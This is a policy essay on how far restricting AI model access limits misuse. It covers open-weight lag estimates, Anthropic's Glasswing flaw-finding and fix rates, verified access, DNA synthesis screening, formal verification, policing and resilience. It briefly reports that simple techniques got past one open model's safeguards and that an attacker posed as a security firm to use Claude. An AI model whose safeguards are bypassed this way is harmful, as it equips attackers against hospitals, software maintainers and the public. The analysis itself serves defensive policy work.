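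Displacement is usually partial because the alternative is worse for the offender. It may pay less, carry more risk or require a skill that the offender would have to learn, and many people offend only because an easy opportunity is in front of them. How much of a restriction's benefit survives depends on two things:

share of benefit kept = 1 − (share of blocked people who switch × harm of the substitute relative to the original)

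If half of the people a control blocks switch to something half as harmful, the control prevents 75% of the harm they would have caused. If 95% switch to something 90% as harmful, it prevents less than 15%. If the substitute is more harmful than the original, the control can increase total harm.

Professionals are likely to be near the bad end of this range. They already have several methods, can pay to learn another, and will not give up their occupation because one supplier turned them away. The crime studies include few professional offenders and no intelligence services, so they are a poor guide to how either behaves. For AI, the obvious substitute for a restricted hosted model is an open-weight one, and how much capability a misuser loses by switching depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

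### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a common scale of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

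Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful to a defender because it measures the time from the first public use of that level of ability to the day anyone could download it.

The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. The estimate is based on scores in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, a little above a closed model from March (157) and below two from April (162 and 165). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

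The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that they had to break into without help. One of the network attacks had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models did better on the short tasks than on the long attacks, though AISI considers the network evidence weaker because there were fewer networks than tasks.

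The measured lag can vary a lot between tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten when they are private. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train models on material that resembles the public questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of what Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures suggest. The difference between three months and six and a half may therefore come from the choice of tests rather than from anything particular to hacking.

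| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

A newer test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares how well the two models attack three new simulated networks with stronger defences. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations. Less than five months later, anybody with suitable hardware could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at this kind of attack.

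The switch may even save money. In AISI's July tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, but that model did not get as far.

These figures do not apply to everyone. A state service that steals a model file does not have to wait for an open model to be released. Raschka also points out that AI companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, so the capability can exist earlier than the public dates suggest.

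### What a delay is worth

The time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability is the adaptation window, in which defenders can prepare. How much the window helps depends on how quickly they work. If they remove weaknesses at a steady rate, the share that remains when the window closes is

share remaining = 0.5^(length of the window ÷ time taken to halve the weaknesses)

If defenders have a lead of 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate, they will have 22% of their weaknesses left when it ends if they halve them every three months, and 69% if each halving takes a year.

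| Lead | Halved every 3 months | Halved every 6 months | Halved every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 84% |
| 6.5 months | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 50% |

In this model, only the ratio of the delay to the repair time matters, so repairing software twice as fast helps as much as doubling the delay. If a defender is slow to make repairs, a few extra months of restriction achieve very little.

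The percentages make the defender's position look better than it is. If a network began with ten serious weaknesses and each had an independent 22% chance of surviving, there would be a 92% chance that at least one survived. The model also leaves out new weaknesses, which programmers create all the time. But sensible defenders repair the most dangerous weaknesses first, so the ones that survive should do less damage on average.

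### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis, counts more than 10,000 flaws found. It also acknowledges that the head start has ended. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, can build complete attacks by itself, and in Anthropic's tests simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found in July that the safeguards of open-weight models barely hindered it.

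Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it finds in open-source programs and reports to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 had a fix. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counted nearly 12,000 more findings and just 15 more fixes.

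Maintainers had repaired about 4% of the flaws they knew about. They had fixed 217, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had told them about another 4,866 without recording a fix. The 4% is a fairer measure than the 0.6% of all 37,966 findings that had been fixed, because maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Even if the average report was only two months old, defenders who halve their weaknesses once a year would have repaired about 11% of the reported flaws.

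The time people have to review possible flaws limits both the companies that find them and the maintainers who receive the reports. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws on its list but had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some findings turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, and reviewing mistaken reports takes time away from real ones. VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

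These figures probably make the programme look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's list covers only open-source software. The count therefore leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The delay may have helped large companies a great deal while doing very little for volunteer projects.

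A security fix protects users only once it is installed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for a popular web browser, which show roughly where the flaws were. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers for a short while, and the defenders' lead of several months shrinks further if users are slow to update.

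It is hard to tell how much harm the delay prevented. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 became available. A run of serious flaws in popular software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly believes the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. The calm in September was weak evidence anyway, because large companies had spent more than four months finding and repairing flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. It does not show that May would have been calm if Mythos had leaked in April.

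### When somebody else makes the same discovery

Secrecy can delay misuse only until another team makes the same discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

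Two rival companies reached this point within "recent months", according to the statement, without sharing their work. This suggests that they mainly needed a sufficiently capable model, and that a third team with such a model may well succeed too. The companies seem to expect this. They note that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

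Two discoveries are a small sample. Both companies are American, have some of the strongest models and probably use similar methods, so a less advanced team might take much longer. They have not said whether they found exactly the same weaknesses. The announcement also gives other people a reason to look, since it confirms that there is something to find. The physicists in Livermore's bomb-design experiment had the same advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos, because they already knew that a bomb could be built.

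Secrecy is useful here because organisations can use the time to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their own systems, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An open-weight model that could find the weaknesses would arrive in mid-June, about when the two companies finish, if it took six and a half months from the announcement, or in early March if it took three. Both guesses may be too short, since the usual lag is measured against public models and these were unreleased. But most organisations will move more slowly than an AI company that has known about the problem for months. Delay will not protect messages that an intelligence service has already recorded, if the weaknesses affect how those messages were encrypted.

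### Giving defenders the capability first

A company that withholds a model from everyone wastes much of the time available to adapt, because defenders cannot use the model to prepare. Verified access avoids this by giving vetted users access first.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how access controls might work for an AI assistant. Experts would sort sensitive subjects into categories by risk. Basic biology would stay open to everybody, a moderately risky category would require proof of identity, and the riskiest would require a professional certificate, such as one for handling dangerous microbes. The provider would check each answer before sending it. If the user had not qualified for the answer's category, the provider could refuse and explain what proof was missing. In doubtful cases, it could answer but keep a closer record.

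A certificate is harder to fake than a good reason for asking. Requiring one should help most with dangerous projects that a misuser can split into ordinary-looking questions, since the misuser would still need the certificate to ask each one.

The burden on honest users may be small. Identity checks cost less than $2 per person, and Wybitul estimates that requiring one for every question about disease-causing microbes would affect only 0.85% of requests. For questions that providers refuse today, the scheme is an improvement, because honest specialists could get an answer. It is less attractive for questions that providers now answer freely, because every specialist would have to go through a check to stop a few misusers.

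Companies began doing something like this for hacking in 2026, although they mostly checked organisations instead of individual questions. The first members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its scheme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting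 AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Z.ai tried a much shorter version, letting vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. A defender who halves the number of weaknesses every three months would remove about 10% of them in two weeks.

#### False papers, insiders and small defenders

An identity check does little against a state intelligence service that can create a real company with employees and a website. The group that used Claude to attack 30 organisations in 2025 pretended to be a security firm, and a more patient group could set up a real one. Certificates are stronger evidence, but an expert who intends misuse may have earned one honestly.

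Every organisation that joins also brings in its staff. Suppose 100 organisations each let 50 people use a restricted model, and each person has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance of at least one misuse a year is then 99%. If careful vetting reduced each person's chance to 0.001%, the overall chance would fall to about 5%. Anthropic and OpenAI can at least monitor these people, because the models stay on servers the companies control. Nobody could monitor the user who legitimately obtained the file for Meta's first Llama model and then leaked it.

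Small defenders are the most likely to be left out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* describes Glasswing as an "elite and limited commercial consortium". A company can quickly check a well-known bank, but it gets less reward for the extra work of checking a volunteer who maintains one program from home, or a two-person security firm in a country whose documents it does not recognise. Wybitul suggests that manual review could handle such cases, and also worries about privacy, since a provider would link real names to sensitive questions.

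Large members can indirectly protect many small organisations. For example, a hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. Anthropic has also started to scan open-source programs for free if their maintainers ask. The maintainers don't have to qualify for access to the model, but they still have to deal with the resulting reports.

### Does restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

Some security specialists think restriction hurts defenders more than attackers, because defenders mostly obey the rules and lose access, while attackers use an open-weight model or sign up under a false name. Saxe complains that defenders could not use Mythos just when attackers gained a nearly comparable model that nobody could take away.

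When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to use AI to investigate a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. Its investigators presumably had to show the models what the intruder had done, and a filter can block that because it closely resembles planning a break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

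In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues expect AI to make tailored attacks cheap enough to use on small targets that were not worth the effort before. They argue that access controls "fall apart" once models are widely available. They also argue that defenders need AI that can attack their own systems, because software that only looks for flaws cannot predict which ones an attacker will use.

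Critics reply that equal access does not give defenders an equal chance. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, adds that the most powerful AI may be expensive to run, in which case a defender would have to pay to examine every system, while an attacker could pay to examine only one part.

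The repair figures support the reply, because a better way to find flaws is not the main need of maintainers who already have 4,866 unrepaired ones on their list. Open access to a stronger model would bring them more reports and more capable attackers at the same time. The Hugging Face case supports the critics of restriction just as clearly, since the investigators needed the help immediately and had the skill to use it.

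People would disagree much less about what restriction achieves if they specified when. While attackers have no good substitute for a model, withholding it from the public denies them some capability, and giving it to vetted defenders puts those defenders ahead. Once an equally good model is available to download, the restriction mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. By the end of 2026, downloadable models had at least roughly matched the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April, and had matched most of what AISI could measure in Mythos 5. A company that restricts a model to hinder attackers should expect to relax the restriction within months and apply it to the next model instead.

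Zhuo and colleagues also see a use for restriction. They want defenders to build AI that can attack, but would confine it to audited test networks and use what it learns to train separate models that can only defend. This would limit access to the attacking AI until others build the same thing.

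## What protects people once determined experts have the capability?

A company can keep a dangerous model to itself for some months, but then somebody publishes one that is about as good. After that, protection has to come from downstream defences, which block, detect or limit harm after a misuser has the capability. Most of these defences work whether the misuser has a hosted model, an open-weight model or no AI at all, but they vary widely in which misusers they affect.

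### Ingredients and DNA orders

Somebody with perfect instructions for a chemical or biological weapon still needs the materials to make it. Rescorla therefore expects defence against such weapons to happen mostly in the physical world, where governments can restrict ingredients, notice who tries to buy them and send the police.

Noticing warning signs helps only if somebody investigates them. In December 2010, Norwegian customs gave the security police a list of people who had bought from a chemicals seller in Poland. One of them, Anders Behring Breivik, had spent about $20. The security police had not looked into his purchase by July 2011, when he killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and guns at a youth camp. An official inquiry concluded in 2012 that the security police could have become aware of him before the attacks if they had worked better.

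No ingredient in biology is as easy to guard as plutonium, but synthetic DNA probably comes closest. Laboratories order it by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it back. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a search through more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, that found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way to engineer a pandemic virus requires it, and only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces. Each order also identifies the customer and the sequence they want.

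Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds growing agreement that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but investigate the customer's work only when an order matches the list. This spares most honest buyers the slower check of their work.

#### What the law requires

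Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for about two decades. In The Scientist article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one supplier calls the industry's shared protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software NIST has tested. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must block any job the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for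 offline use. Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The federal screening requirement does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Other American laws still forbid suppliers to send certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*. A Senate bill from January 2026 would require screening for private sales too, but Congress has not passed it.

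Critics quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report, welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but pointed out gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous microbe. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

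Other countries are further behind. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), Britain has voluntary guidance, while the European Union is considering a mandate with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. China has a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA but no national policy, though some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily. American rules may reach some foreign suppliers anyway, because American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American grants.

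#### How much screening is enough?

NTI has estimated that the companies in the main voluntary scheme hold about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. IFP's target for 2030 is also 80%, but of companies rather than sales. The difference matters because a few large suppliers can make most of the sales, while a determined buyer needs only one careless small supplier.

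A simple calculation shows how protection depends on the share of suppliers who screen orders. Suppose that suppliers who screen catch 90% of the dangerous orders they receive, that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen, and that the buyer needs only one successful order.

| Share of suppliers that screen | First order succeeds | At least one of five orders succeeds, if refusals have no consequences |
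|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |

Even 80% coverage does little to stop a patient buyer who can keep trying after each refusal, unless the first refusal brings the police. The duty to report flagged orders may therefore be the most valuable part of the American policy, if somebody investigates the reports.

IFP's own model also includes people who never place an order because they fear being caught. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, the benefits grow quickly above 50% or 60%, and the whole system fails if the buyer can identify the suppliers that don't screen. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars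 did. This suggests that hidden screening could deter professional criminals, who offend repeatedly and expect to be caught eventually, but it is weaker evidence about somebody who needs to succeed only once.

The certification scheme also undermines the secrecy IFP wants. Researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so presumably everybody else can find out too. A law covering every supplier would remove this problem within a country.

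Supporters of screening have become more cautious about it. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio backs the same targets as IFP, but its staff accept in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that new laboratory techniques have made screening gene-length orders insufficient by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless those methods improve. Sentinel Bio is starting work on other choke points, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens, and on ways to pass warning signs to the police.

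Screening DNA orders mostly affects amateurs and small groups that have to buy DNA from strangers. It does little about a state that can make its own DNA or an insider who already works with a dangerous microbe. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so there is no record of screening stopping an attack. But IFP reports that testers posing as customers have obtained hazardous sequences, which is good evidence that the present system is too weak.

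### Better software

The corresponding defence against computer attacks is software with fewer flaws. Finding and fixing flaws one at a time has left volunteer maintainers with thousands of reported flaws still to fix. Rescorla doubts that this approach can work for most existing software in the short term, because attackers have similar tools and will probably find many of the same flaws before the fixes reach users.

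Bobby Holley of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more hopeful. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Holley argues that the number of defects is finite, so defenders can eventually remove them all. Rescorla thinks Holley may be right in the end, but points out that Mozilla had the model before attackers did, an advantage that a hospital running ten-year-old software did not have.

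Programmers can also prevent a whole class of flaws at once. In older languages such as C, a mistake can make a program read or write outside the part of memory it is meant to use, and an attacker may exploit this to take control. Languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes automatically. Google reported in 2024 that the share of vulnerabilities in its Android phone software caused by memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% over about five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone, and its flaws became rarer as people found and fixed them.

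AI may also make it practical to rewrite old code. Rescorla describes how the developers of Bun, a tool for running web programs, used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to Rust in less than two weeks. Bun was not written in C, so this is only indirect evidence about the C programs that most need rewriting. Engineers also have difficulty reviewing so much new code, and they may have to trust that the AI has not added new mistakes.

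A machine-checked proof removes some of that need for trust. Someone writes down a property the program should have, such as never accessing memory outside its bounds, and then writes a proof that it always does. A separate, much simpler program checks every step of the proof. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

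Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing flaws it found. Anderljung and Hazell wrote in 2023 that defenders might eventually become invulnerable if flawless code was possible at all. Small programs can evidently be flawless with respect to a narrow property.

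Proofs are the only defence here that works as well against an intelligence service as against a teenager, because neither can find a flaw that does not exist. But a proof covers only the property somebody specified. For example, one of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error. It applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. Such a program could still have a bad password rule or run on a flawed chip.

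#### Proving who is calling

Attackers often deceive people instead of breaking into software. Rescorla describes two frauds that no software fix would have prevented. A mother paid $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice, and a Swiss businessman sent several million francs to someone who sounded like his partner.

To counter voice fraud, Rescorla recommends making it easier to prove who is calling. Telephone companies can already verify many calling numbers, and a digital driving licence could confirm a caller's name. Against faked news pictures, he recommends that cameras and publishers digitally sign genuine pictures, because software for detecting fakes is unreliable. Most cameras do not sign pictures yet, many social networks strip the signatures out, and a skilled attacker can take the signing key from a camera. Rescorla calls signatures a partial solution. He expects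 no complete solution to voice fraud, because fraudsters usually claim an emergency, which makes normal checks seem heartless.

### Catching the people responsible

Professional criminals need to talk to each other, move money and hire help, which exposes them however good their tools are. The police exploited this with EncroChat, a company that sold modified phones for sending encrypted messages. A phone cost about €1,000, plus about €1,500 for six months of service, and the police considered most of the customers criminals.

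In the spring of 2020, French and Dutch investigators got into the network and read messages for more than two months. In June the company noticed the breach and told its customers to throw their phones away. By June 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests, prison sentences totalling 7,134 years, and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen money and property. Britain's National Crime Agency said the messages also let police act on more than 200 threats to life.

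EncroChat had more than 60,000 users, so the arrests amount to about 11% of them, or somewhat less if some of the people arrested never owned one of the phones. That is a high rate for experienced criminals who had paid specifically to avoid arrest. Many of the rest looked for another network. Substitution normally weakens a control, but here it led users to networks that police could monitor. Some moved to Sky ECC, which police also broke into, and then to Anom, which the FBI was secretly running. Anom grew from about 3,000 active users to 9,000 in the three months after American prosecutors charged the head of Sky's parent company.

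Criminals who buy access to AI from a reseller depend on a supplier in the same way, and investigators could watch or impersonate that supplier. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have this weakness, but it still has to collect its ransom.

The threat of punishment deters only people who can be caught. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2020 it charged six Russian officers over attacks that included NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017. None of the eleven has stood trial. The charges publicly identified who was responsible and made foreign travel riskier for the officers, but neither China nor Russia had any reason to hand them over.

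The threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die or thinks the attack will never be traced. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats faster attribution of biological attacks as a form of deterrence, which is sensible when the attacker is a government or wants to stay free. Faster attribution cannot deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo if its leaders want the catastrophe more than they fear the consequences.

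### Agreements between states

Courts cannot reach foreign intelligence services, so governments have to bargain with or threaten each other. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen steeply. But the fall had begun about a year before the agreement, perhaps because of the 2014 American charges against Chinese military officers or a reorganisation of the Chinese military, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

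The agreement had a modest aim. It covered something both governments could do without and left out ordinary spying, which neither would have given up. It probably led to a quieter year or two.

Agreements between countries can also make criminals easier to catch by denying them refuge abroad, as the 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba did with hijackers. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of REvil, a ransomware group, at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine about six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. Countries stop helping each other in this way when relations break down, and the worst attacks are most likely when relations are bad.

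To deter an attack by threatening retaliation, a government must know whom to blame and have a proportionate response to threaten. Both are harder for a computer intrusion than for a missile attack. Deterrence has worked best against large-scale destruction, where the victim would have strong reason to retaliate, and very poorly against espionage.

### Recovery

When every other defence fails, people depend on being able to recover, as the Danish shipping company Maersk did after the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. Russian military intelligence released the malware through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it destroyed data on computers far outside Ukraine. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. This took about ten days, during which staff ran ports and ships partly on paper. The company estimated that the attack cost it up to $300 million.

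Maersk was also lucky. The program wiped every copy but one of the system that controlled access to the company's network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. A company can get the same protection by deliberately keeping one copy disconnected.

Backups can restore damaged data regardless of who attacked or how, so skilled attackers target the backups first. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said that the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Backups do not help against theft, because restoring a hospital's records does not make a patient's stolen diagnosis secret again.

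In biology, the nearest thing to a backup is public health capacity, meaning the ability to detect an outbreak, treat patients and produce vaccines. Gronvall told *Science* that DNA screening was necessary but only one measure among many, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness. That spending would help whether the next pandemic came from nature or a laboratory.

Early detection is especially valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that doctors notice two weeks earlier is about 25 times smaller (2^(14/3)) when they start to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of biological threat, so it seems the system could improve a lot.

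Vaccines come too late to protect the first victims. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. It expects that if an attack came soon, people would stay at home and wait, much as they did in 2020. IFP wants DNA screening because it would give time to develop better defences.

### Defend first, because the models are already out

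People's priorities among these defences depend partly on what they think can still be prevented. Rescorla thinks misuse by skilled people can't be prevented, because capable open-weight models are already out of anyone's control. Repairing a water company's software protects it from attacks using any of those models and later ones. Rescorla would start with critical systems such as hospitals and power, and with widely used open-source programs that no large company maintains. Many of these have very little money, so he sees this as a job for governments.

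However, defence is slow. Rescorla concedes that attackers are likely to outpace defenders for some time, and a power company may need years to replace equipment that a model can attack tomorrow. If so, relying on defence means accepting a lot of harm in the meantime.

Rescorla's priorities are a partial answer. Defenders can prevent the worst damage without repairing everything. For example, a power company can disconnect a vulnerable control system long before it can afford a new one. Restricting access can also give the slowest defenders a few more months, which is a reason to do both, but that is not enough time for a defender who needs five years.

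### Make resilience central

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they think that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and that this gives institutions time to shape them. Their view develops an argument from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

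Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". The case for resilience is strongest when nobody knows what the next attack will look like. DNA screeners and filters have to recognise a dangerous sequence or question, but a hospital with spare beds and paper procedures can cope with an epidemic, a ransomware attack or a flood. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe, though they accept that slowing down can provide valuable time.

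One weakness is that criminal gangs adapt much faster than hospitals do. Kapoor and colleagues might rightly answer that this is why institutions need reform, but reform is slow too.

A more basic objection is that some harms cannot be undone. A company can recover from losing its computers for ten days, but recovery does not help people who die in the first month of an epidemic, and an attack could destroy the society that was supposed to recover. The best reply is that resilience includes limiting damage as it happens. Clean indoor air and stocks of good masks would prevent infections from the first day, even if nobody knew which germ was coming. Such measures make irreversible harm smaller and less likely, but they would not be enough against a sufficiently destructive attack, which is the case Bostrom's argument starts from.

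### Watch people before they act

Bostrom imagines a bomb that could be made from glass, metal and a battery. Nothing could protect a city from the explosion, and the threat of punishment would not deter everyone. If millions of people could build such a bomb, the only protection left would be to stop each person who tried before they finished.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom describes an extreme form of preventive policing. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and human officers review whatever it flags. He does not propose that governments build this now, but he argues that if a technology let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, a society without some means of very thorough preventive policing would probably be destroyed. He adds that states would also need effective global governance,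 since a single country that failed to police its own people could ruin everyone else.

A government with such a surveillance system could use it to find journalists and opposition politicians as easily as bomb-makers. Governments have already used Pegasus, a spying tool sold for fighting crime and terrorism, in this way. Bostrom recognises the danger and warns that even building the system for emergencies creates a risk that somebody will switch it on. Because almost everyone screened would be innocent, even a low error rate would also produce many false alarms. If the software screened eight billion people with the same 0.05% false-positive rate as Anthropic's best filter, officers would have four million innocent people to investigate.

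Preventive policing need not cover everyone. Police investigating EncroChat read the messages of one network, and DNA screening covers one kind of purchase. Courts can require warrants, and auditors can check who searched for what. These limits make abuse less likely, but targeted policing works only when the dangerous activity has some distinctive feature to watch for. Making Bostrom's bomb has no such feature, because the ingredients are in every house. Targeted policing is much easier to accept than surveillance of everyone, but it gives no protection against the bomb that motivated the argument. Surveillance of everyone is hard to justify until somebody shows that such a technology exists, and by then it may be too late to build the surveillance system.

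### Do not build it, or do not release it

Never creating the capability is much simpler. Nobody can steal, copy or jailbreak a model that does not exist, and one decision by a developer can spare thousands of hospitals and power companies the cost of defending themselves. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Many of them worry mainly about losing control of the AI itself, but the ban would also keep it from people who would misuse it.

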